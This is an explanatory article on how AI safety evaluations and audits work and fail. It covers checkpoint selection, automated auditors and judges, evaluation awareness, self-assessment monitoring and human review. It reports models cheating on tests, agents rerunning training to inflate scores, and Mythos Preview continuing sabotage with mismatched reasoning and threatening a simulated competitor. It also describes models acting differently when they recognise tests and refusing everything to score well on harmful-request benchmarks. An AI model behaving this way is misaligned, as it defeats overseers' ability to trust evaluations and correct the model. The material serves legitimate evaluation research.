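Two Google models differ by almost 55 percentage points, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rate. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them. A low rate still doesn't guarantee that a model will behave well in other kinds of work, especially since the scenarios mix exploiting a scorer with carelessness towards other people's files.

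Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found higher cheating rates for OpenAI's earlier models in its own cybersecurity tests, which counted leaving the scope of the task or breaking an explicit rule as cheating. All five models in the tests cheated at least once. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the model that searched the transcripts for cheating may have missed some. The two sets of tests are too different to show whether newer models cheat less.

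Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't solve the problem. When AISI asked, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### Testing checkpoints until one passes

A safety test can lose value even if no model trains on it, because developers can use it to select which model to release. They save many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and test them as they go. If a checkpoint fails, they change something and test the next one. They continue until one passes, so any model they release will have passed.

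A checkpoint can pass a test by luck. Suppose it passes if it misbehaves in at most two of 100 test scenarios. A checkpoint that misbehaves in 1% of situations passes about 92% of the time, and one that misbehaves in 5% passes about 12% of the time. A single pass is good evidence, since the better checkpoint is almost eight times as likely to achieve it. But suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints that all misbehave in 5% of situations. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. The fact that one eventually passed is then almost no evidence that it is safe.

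Real checkpoints of the same model tend to fail the same scenarios, so testing 20 of them gives fewer than 20 independent chances of a lucky pass. A developer can also retest the chosen checkpoint on 100 new scenarios of the same kind, which a bad checkpoint would again pass only 12% of the time. The retest helps less if the developer's repairs changed the model's behaviour only in situations that resemble the test, and not at all if the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

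Defenders of the practice reply that testers invent new attacks for each checkpoint, which are harder to withstand than a fixed list of questions. This only delays the problem, because a developer who keeps training until the testers find nothing is still selecting for models that get past those testers. Defenders also argue that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at an earlier checkpoint, when it was less capable. The absence of such slips is reasonable evidence that current models are not deceptive, but it becomes weaker as models get better at hiding their behaviour earlier in training.

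Developers can also give more weight to tests that had less influence on training. None of the evaluations in Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.8 used the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as its training, and many covered behaviour that the training did not directly target. However, Anthropic tested the model throughout the later stages of training, so the results could still have influenced what Anthropic did next. The safest arrangement is to hold back one test until all other work is finished. If the model fails that test and the developer then fixes the model, the test has influenced training too, and the developer needs a new one.

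### Claude as an alignment researcher

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to get the highest safety score they could. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

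The score came from three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, which is zero if any figure is zero, so agents had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%.

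The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the questions. Chen and colleagues also held out a benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour that the agents knew nothing about. The held-out benchmark for deception was a different one, but the one for power seeking consisted of other games from the same collection. As further checks, they tried the methods on larger models and ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one model questions another in newly invented scenarios.

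The gains carried over to the held-out benchmark, where the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the audits found less misbehaviour in almost every comparison. The audits are the cleanest evidence, because the researchers had used the held-out results to choose which of the leading methods to audit and test on larger models.

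The amount of improvement that carried over from the benchmarks to the audits varied a lot. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on the benchmarks they were optimising, while the best idea from human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, closed 20%. In the audits, the winning method lowered the deception score from 7.5 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), which is only 28% of the possible improvement. For prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the possible improvement. An audit score is based on the worst moment in a conversation, so it is not directly comparable with a benchmark score.

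Chen and colleagues also audited some methods further down the leaderboard.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all of the improvement, and those at the top did little or no better. This would be expected if the top methods owed their extra points to luck or to quirks of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues leave the question open, because four methods for each of two kinds of misbehaviour are too few to rule out slow but real progress.

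Optimising a single benchmark worked much less well. When a team of agents saw scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On a second benchmark it closed 2%, and on a third the model did worse than before training (−12%). In a larger experiment with disguised harmful requests, three teams each optimised a different benchmark. All three improved their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on tests they hadn't seen was close to zero.

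A model can also score well on a benchmark of harmful requests by refusing everything. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that caused too many needless refusals, and these methods often scored highest. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 29%.

The reported methods all lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions. For five of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the loss was between 9.5 and 12 points. The pass/fail check for general ability did not detect these losses. It used only 200 questions, so it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

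The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent retrained the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. This is the checkpoint problem on a small scale. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the study reports came from cheating. The monitor that looked for cheating was itself a Claude model, so it may have missed tricks that other Claude models would also miss.

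In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% in a Petri audit of all ten kinds of misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But this time Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent test, and the 65% may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

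## Safety audits in which models question and score other models

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. Many of those scores come from an automated behavioural audit, in which models question the new model and score the result. On this audit, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 to be its most aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its developers intend. The later Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse.

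### How Anthropic's audit works

People write most of the scenarios. Some describe attempts to misuse the model, some give it a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and others are ordinary requests or strange situations that might provoke unexpected behavior.

Suppose a scenario tests whether a model acting as a shop's customer-service agent will lie about the refund policy if its manager tells it to. Another model, called the investigator, receives this description, writes the manager's instructions, plays a customer who wants a refund, and invents the results of anything the tested model looks up. It can also insert earlier replies that the tested model never gave, or rewind the conversation and try a different approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. Anthropic uses a separate prompted model to catch simulated users and tools that behave unrealistically.

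A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as deception of the user, flattery, help with fraud and needless refusals. Software averages the scores for each dimension across all sessions.

The table shows three audits from 2026. A "helpful-only" version of a model lacks the usual safety training, so it is less likely to refuse to play a criminal. A dash means the number is not given here.

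| Tested model | Sessions | Scenarios | Investigator and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | about 2,400 | about 770 | Helpful-only Opus 4.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | about 2,300 | about 1,150 | Helpful-only Opus 4.6 in one set, Mythos Preview in the other |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | about 2,600 | – | Helpful-only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |

Until April, Anthropic always used an older model as the investigator, to reduce the risk of a model grading its own work too leniently. Mythos Preview was much better than older models at inventing realistic scenarios and provoking bad behaviour, so Anthropic ran every scenario twice, once with Mythos Preview as the investigator and once with an older model. Anthropic also let the investigator give the tested model a real, isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code.

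An investigator agent can also choose what to investigate. To audit Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 20 agents in parallel, pooled their findings, had a model propose 20 new lines of inquiry, and repeated this about 50 times. The agents found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions to make controlled drugs, but occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question.

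### What the average score can hide

An average score can hide the difference between occasional severe misbehaviour and constant mild misbehaviour. If the judge gives one model a 9 for misuse in a quarter of sessions and a 1 in the rest, and gives another model a 3 every time, both average 3. Anthropic makes the same point by comparing a model that explains chemical weapons a quarter of the time with one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party. It publishes charts that show how often a behaviour occurs separately from how severe it is.

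An audit may miss rare behaviour entirely. The Opus 4.6 scores came from about 100,000 calls to the tested model, far fewer than a released model handles. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of early versions of Mythos Preview, it found clearly dishonest actions in fewer than 0.0002% of responses. At a rate of 0.0002%, 100,000 calls would have an 18% chance of containing at least one case (1 − 0.999998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰). An audit should have a better chance because its scenarios are meant to provoke bad behaviour, but only if somebody has thought of a scenario that triggers it.

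A good score in one setting may not carry over to another. In a small trial in which Opus 4.6 operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard, the investigator got it to fill a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic found that some kinds of misuse in this trial were much rarer or absent in text conversations.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent. The tests, which included a large automated audit, found no reason to withhold it. The most worrying behaviour appeared later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic gives several reasons why the tests missed this behaviour, including that the investigator model has trouble simulating very long work sessions and that the short deadline focused attention on the most obvious failures.

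### Petri, the open-source version

Petri, a public tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works in much the same way but has fewer scenarios and simulates all users and tools. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise. It also mentions that the UK AI Security Institute has used Petri in its research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Petri to check the training methods that their Claude agents had found.

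Petri works with any developer's models, so it allows comparisons that the internal audit doesn't. To compare Mythos Preview with other models, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as investigators. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scored every transcript, and Anthropic averaged the three scores. Across 362 sessions per model, an early version of Mythos Preview scored at or near the top on the safety measures.

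Averaging scores limits the influence of any one judge, but it can also hide a correct warning. If one judge gives a transcript a 7 for deception and the other two each give it a 1, the average is 3. A team that uses several judges should have someone read the transcripts on which the judges disagree most.

If the scenarios are published, future models may be trained on them and learn to recognise the test. Anthropic therefore keeps parts of its internal audit secret, so outsiders can't inspect the scenarios behind its main scores.

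### Opus 4.6 and its own test software

In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A model with harmful goals could have used this access to influence its own test results.

Anthropic considered the risk small because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It still expected the problem to grow, because hurried teams may accept code they don't fully understand.

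Critics replied that the second reason is circular, because the finding of no evidence came partly from software that Opus 4.6 had helped repair. They also complained that Anthropic promised to monitor the risk and develop mitigations but named none. *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case* lists the disclosure among several worrying findings and objects that Anthropic released the model anyway.

The charge of circularity is fair for the internal tests, but the first reason doesn't depend on them, and outside organisations also tested Opus 4.6. Deliberate sabotage would also have required the model to make changes that helped it without anyone on the team noticing.

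An unintentional mistake seems more likely, like the one Meta's benchmark-building agent made when it lowered a pass mark. For example, a model repairing a safety test could remove a check that keeps failing for a good reason. The test would then run smoothly and produce a better score.

Later documents describe general safeguards but no rule against using a model on its own tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists reviews of proposed code changes, isolated environments for training and evaluations, and monitoring of both. A code review could catch a removed check if the reviewer understands what the check was for. In its earlier risk assessment for Mythos Preview, Anthropic set a goal of improving the coverage of its internal monitoring, and rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Models continued to be used on their own tests, and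 the June system card describes Claude repairing and running a test pipeline.

A team can reduce the risk with little work by keeping a few transcripts with known correct scores and regrading them after every change to the test software. If the scores change, someone has to find out why before the team uses the new version. The model that makes the repairs shouldn't be able to edit those transcripts or their scores.

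### When the judges come from one family

All the judges in the table above are Claude models. They come from the same company and probably share much of their training data and many of their methods, so they may overlook the same things. If a new model and its judge both accept a bad excuse for a harmful request, the judge will give the transcript a good score.

Anthropic looked for favouritism by comparing the two sets of sessions for Mythos Preview. The details varied with the investigator, but the general trends did not. Mythos Preview never did significantly worse than an older model on a measure in one set and significantly better on it in the other. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview didn't inflate its own scores much, but weak evidence against a shared blind spot, because both judges would miss the same behaviour and still agree. Anthropic's test of whether Claude scores transcripts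 more leniently when they are labelled as Claude's has the same limitation.

People can catch what the judge missed, but this depends on which transcripts they read. In the Opus 4.6 audit, staff reviewed transcripts that had scored highly for misuse and found that a user could often trick the model into writing hateful posts by claiming to need them to train a hate-speech filter. If the judge had accepted that excuse too, it would have given those transcripts low scores, and this review would not have included them.

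Someone therefore also has to read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge considered harmless. If 1% of those contain a serious failure, someone who reads 100 has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reading transcripts also helps people interpret the scores. In an exercise with models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, scores alone were not enough to tell some of the dangerous models from merely erratic ones, and Anthropic needed a human reviewer to separate them.

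Outside tests are more independent than the internal audit, and their results were less favorable to Mythos Preview. The audit showed improvements on almost every safety measure. Outside testers never saw the model sabotage safety research unprompted. But when they had it continue work in which sabotage had already begun, an early version actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it did or reported, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that this situation may never arise in real use, because some model would first have to start the sabotage.

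Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated vending-machine business, also found an earlier version of Mythos Preview much more aggressive than its predecessors. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off the supplies to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic hadn't done much testing of this kind itself. It called the result valuable evidence and regretted that Andon Labs couldn't test the final version.

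Outside tests may cover only part of a model's safety. For example, METR (2026) tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research, which is a question about its abilities, not its intentions. Outside testers are also limited by how much access they get.

A third check is to read the model's activations, which may reveal something missing from both the transcript and the judge's comments. But Anthropic has also used Claude models to interpret activations, so this check doesn't always provide an independent judgment. *Risk Report* includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment itself. Such a review can catch factual errors but may rest on the same assumptions as the assessment.

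Of these checks, outside tests most changed the assessment of Mythos Preview, because the testers chose different situations as well as different graders. Replacing only the Claude judge with another company's model would help less. The new judge might share some of Claude's blind spots, as the models in Kohli's panel did with each other, and it could score only the situations the investigator created.

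### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic also has Claude check for misuse after release. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a short hidden instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence reason. Claude has just processed the conversation, so the check needs little extra computing.

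On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, prompted as a classifier, had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%.

These figures measure agreement between two models, not the share of all misuse that Claude finds. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger model flags 800 of them. If Claude flags 78% of those 800, it finds 624. Nobody has measured how many of the other 200 it flags, so its true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. If the two models tend to miss the same conversations, the rate is close to the lower figure.

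If the stronger model would flag one conversation in 1,000, then in a million conversations Claude would flag 780 of those 1,000 and about 10,000 others, or 1% of the rest. Only about 7% of Claude's flags would match the stronger model's. Some of the other 10,000 could be real misuse that the stronger model missed, but only human review or other independent evidence can show which ones.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), explains how Anthropic trained Claude to do this. Mythos Preview read the safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to learn from. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude partly for assigning priorities close to Mythos Preview's. If the classifier behind the 78% runs on Mythos Preview or a closely related model, the figure partly measures how well Claude learned to imitate that model.

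Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because Claude still caught nearly as many cases of cyberattacks or of financial fraud when Anthropic removed all such examples from the training data. The method has also found misuse that other tools missed, including more than 100,000 serious violations by a single customer that involved child abuse. Anthropic reported these to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These finds show that the method is useful, but not how much misuse it misses.

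O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, worries about asking a model to report a conversation in which it has just been fooled. A separate filter may understand the conversation less well, but it was not affected by the trick that worked on Claude. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that a model can't get around by persuasion.

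Every night, software groups the method's flags by customer and sends the accounts with many serious ones to Anthropic's safety team. This makes false positives less of a problem, since an innocent customer is unlikely to collect dozens of them in a day. Anthropic does not rely on the method to block attacks as they happen. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of that use, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because a blocked attacker learns which message to rephrase.

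### When the tested model recognises the audit

An audit is useful only if the model behaves in invented situations as it would in real ones. Models increasingly notice the difference, a problem known as evaluation awareness. When outside testers asked Mythos Preview to tell real transcripts from recreated ones, it was right 78% of the time. In tests where nobody asked, it mentioned that it might be in a test only 12% of the time. Anthropic therefore can't assume that a model that doesn't mention a test is unaware of it.

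Evaluators outside Anthropic have also raised this concern. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and named evaluation awareness as its main concern about the alignment assessment. METR rated the claim that the model could not be hiding harmful goals as "Uncertain". Another evaluator, Apollo Research, found that Meta's Muse Spark named both Apollo and METR in its reasoning and recognised scenarios as classic traps.

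For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was aware of being evaluated. An investigator with tools for reading activations examined each audit transcript, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no sign of awareness, 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model did, and 6 or more means the activations connect it to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the results with those for earlier models.

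| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Taken literally, the figure means that in 43% of transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. cheema credits Anthropic with measuring this and admitting that it lowers confidence in the results, but objects that the system card's wording is confusing and that some results are missing. cheema's bigger complaint is that the card has little or no information on whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

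That omission matters because the 43% figure is compatible with very different underlying rates of misbehaviour. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of sessions. If awareness of being tested never prevented any, the rate among unaware models would also be 2%. If it prevented misbehaviour in one in ten of the 43% of sessions, the rate without it would be 6.3%. The 43% also rests on a model grader's classifications, which are hard to check because people can't easily provide reliable labels for whether a model takes something to be a test.

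Measuring how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour requires changing that awareness and observing the behaviour. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 by suppressing the activations associated with being tested. Misbehaviour rose modestly, mostly in cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, and Anthropic concluded that a much less aware Opus 4.6 would behave only slightly worse than its audit suggested. It also described the effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour as modest. In the Opus 4.8 tests, however, suppressing a meaningless pattern reduced the model's comments about being tested roughly as much as suppressing a real one did, so some of the change in such experiments may come from disturbing the model at all.

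A simpler experiment suggests a larger effect in the newest model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the result is relevant to the 43%. The result comes from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

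OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the test was for did, improving or worsening them depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

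The two findings may be consistent. The line that peralice added told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour, a strong hint that cheating would count against it. If so, developers should ask what a model thinks a test is measuring as well as whether it has noticed the test. The model's guess may make it look more dangerous than it is if the guess is wrong, or safer than it is if the guess is right.

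Hsu and Arnesen compared audits with real use, which no judge model can do by reading audit transcripts. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. Anthropic has published more about the investigators and judges. In its published comparisons, it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as one of the three Petri judges and tested three Gemini models in simulations of harmful agent behaviour in the summer of 2026.

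Developers can also make audits harder to recognise. Anthropic's investigators sometimes continue real work sessions in which an earlier model behaved badly. This is more realistic than an invented scenario, but Anthropic acknowledges that it favours new models that misbehave in different situations from the old ones. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and monitoring methods from training text. Cam admits that the case rests mostly on intuition and conceptual arguments, and experiments are still under way.

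A model's belief that it is in a test can also be wrong. In some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, the prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the incidents. A model that takes more risks because it believes nothing is real would be dangerous in this situation, so an audit should also check how a model behaves when it is confident it is being tested.

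## Dividing the work between people and agents, and keeping the human part real

In evaluations, people still decide what counts as success, make gold labels, settle disputed cases, read transcripts, approve changes to graders and decide on release. They do some of these jobs because models are not yet good enough at them, a reason that will weaken as models improve. They do others because somebody has to answer for the result, however good the models become.

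### Why people keep these tasks

A shop has to decide how many honest customers its refund agent may turn away to stop a dishonest one. Safety tests involve a similar choice, because a developer can often reduce harmful answers by accepting more needless refusals, or the reverse. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, advice for researchers who study how AI affects its users, asks them to measure both. A model can suggest criteria and find cases where they conflict. But the shop pays for the refunds and loses the customers, so the shop should choose the balance, however capable the model is.

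People make gold labels partly because they are still better than models at some judgments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then turned the scores into 92 pairs, each with a preferred proposal. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The benchmark includes only labels that the researchers were strongly confident about, so it doesn't show how often another researcher or the model would agree on closer calls.

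This advantage is smaller where a benchmark can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude agents searched for ways to reduce misbehaviour in small models, and 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. But where a person's judgment is the only check, a flawed judgment can let an agent's mistakes through.

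If a model eventually labels better than the experts do, a team could use its labels as the standard. The team would still need a model that doesn't share the grader's mistakes, and such models are hard to find, as Kohli's panel showed.

If two employees disagree about a refund because one misread the policy, a model can point out the mistake. If the policy doesn't cover the case, whoever is responsible for the policy has to make a new rule, and the graders then have to apply it. The researchers in *TASTE* discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and Baig and colleagues consider this discussion important for the high agreement. A team that does the same should save the original scores, since people sometimes give in to a more senior colleague.

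People read transcripts because a score shows little about how an agent got its result, and a model's summary may be wrong. AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduces a free tool that turns a long transcript into an interactive report, where reviewers can follow the agent's work and check a model's interpretation against the passages it relied on. As models get better at reading transcripts, people will need to read fewer, but they will still have to read some to find out whether the models have improved.

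A person who reviews changes to graders can catch mistakes, such as when Meta's agent lowered a pass mark because of an invalid model name. Better models should make fewer such mistakes. A conflict of interest, such as Opus 4.6 debugging its own test software, is harder to remove, and a more capable model could exploit it in ways that are harder to notice.

The decision to release a model is mostly a matter of accountability. A customer can sue a company and a board can dismiss its chief executive, but neither can do the same to a model. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) likewise states that the company remains responsible for the safety of its models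 when outsiders assess them. But an executive's approval is worth little if nobody below that executive could have noticed that a score was wrong.

### How review becomes a formality

In September 2026, Anthropic released a tool that helps developers build tests and check graders inside Claude Code, its programming agent. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, describes trying it with a colleague on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. Claude listed several possible faults, asked them to choose one to test, and recommended one involving the rules for transferring a call to a person. They had not read any conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had this problem or whether it mattered. They accepted the recommendation anyway because they assumed most users would do the same.

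Claude then asked them to skim a file of long conversations and report wrong labels in a separate chat. After building a first version of the grader, it showed them only how many cases had received each label and asked whether they would have scored any cases differently. Nobody can tell that from totals, because false passes and false fails can cancel out.

The grader also combined four checks into one verdict. A case failed if the assistant asked for confirmation more than once or not at all, spoke between the caller's consent and the transfer, spoke during or after the transfer, or mentioned its tools aloud. Husain thought only the first check needed a model and code could do the rest. He would have preferred to test one fault at a time.

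This was one trial of a new product, and Husain expects it to change because its author promised to act on the criticism. He was also impressed that Claude found more real problems than other automated tools he had tried. He objected to the order of the steps. He wants people to read the conversations before choosing what to test, and to label each case on the same screen as the conversation.

Showing people the data isn't enough if they see the machine's verdict at the same time. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

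| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

People can also stop looking when a machine raises no alarm. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch the instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that announced most events but missed a few. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. A false pass has a similar effect, because nothing prompts a reviewer to look at that conversation.

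Neither experiment involved a language model, whose written reasons could make a wrong verdict more persuasive or easier to refute. The risk for gold labels is still clear. Suppose a grader misjudges 10% of conversations, and the staff writing the gold labels see its verdicts and go along with half of those mistakes. The team will then measure an error rate of about 5%, half the true rate.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

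A grader that raises too many alarms can also make review useless, because people run out of time or stop taking the alarms seriously. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how MagicSchool monitors its AI tools, which millions of teachers use. The company runs 21 model graders, each checking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise or a mathematical error. Analysts read the flagged answers and decide whether the product needs to change. A separate system alerts teachers to worrying messages as they arrive.

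Over six months, the graders flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined the failures and couldn't confirm 94% of them. On 2,482 invented test cases, the graders raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were correct. At that rate, an analyst would have to read about 167 flags to find one real failure.

The first of the company's three changes was to run most graders up to five times on the same answer and flag the answer only if every run failed it. The software stops as soon as a run passes the answer, so most answers need only one call, and it records split verdicts separately at a lower priority.

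The second change was to choose a model for each grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best for many judgments about tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and other tasks that resembled a checklist.

The third was to rewrite the rubrics so that a grader would fail only clear and serious cases. The grader for excessive praise had failed any answer with three praising phrases close together, even if the answer also gave a student specific corrections. It now fails an answer only if the praise is unambiguously excessive and dominates the answer. A grader for shallow answers flagged 55% of the test cases before the changes and 0.12% after.

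On the same 2,482 cases, the graders now raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The graders also found more real failures, probably because the team had made some rubrics stricter about the most important ones.

To check that the graders hadn't just become lenient, the team planted 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each grader. People checked every one. They also had to write the cases about self-harm and abuse mostly by hand, because commercial models refused to produce realistic examples. The new graders caught all 570, but the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate still extends down to 73.5% for the grader with 12 cases and 95.4% for the one with 79.

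The results probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the team tuned the graders on the same cases it used to report the improvement, and it checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but read all the new ones by hand. The team also doesn't know how many moderate failures the new graders miss. Requiring every run to fail an answer could hide many of these. A grader that fails a mildly rude answer in 80% of independent runs will fail it in all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Rohlfs and colleagues accept the missed failures because the flags only guide later product changes, but they advise against the rule for a system that has to protect students immediately.

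### A review plan for 10,000 graded items

MagicSchool's planted cases test whether its graders catch severe failures, but they don't show how many ordinary ones get through. For that, a team needs random samples. Suppose a grader has marked 10,000 refund conversations, passing 9,000 and failing 1,000. The shop's staff could review them like this:

| Conversations | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
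| Random sample of passes | 300 | Find bad conversations that the grader accepted |
| Random sample of fails | 200 | Find good conversations that it rejected |
| Planted failures | 50 | Test both the grader and the reviewers |
| Second labels on some of the above | 100 | Measure how often the staff agree with each other |

At five minutes per label, the 650 labels take about 54 hours. Software should hide the grader's verdict and mix all the conversations, because reviewers who read the failed ones as a separate batch would know the verdict.

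Teams are most tempted to skip the 300 passes, since nothing seems to be wrong with them. If 1% of all passes were bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if the staff find no bad conversations in the sample, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by its size gives nearly the same limit. The table shows how the limit rises when the sample contains errors.

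| Bad conversations among 300 passes | Upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

A limit of 1% still allows up to 90 bad conversations among the 9,000. To bring it down to 0.1%, the staff would have to read 3,000 passes and find no bad ones. If a failure is rare but very harmful, the team should also search for it directly, for example by having software compare every promised refund with the payment records.

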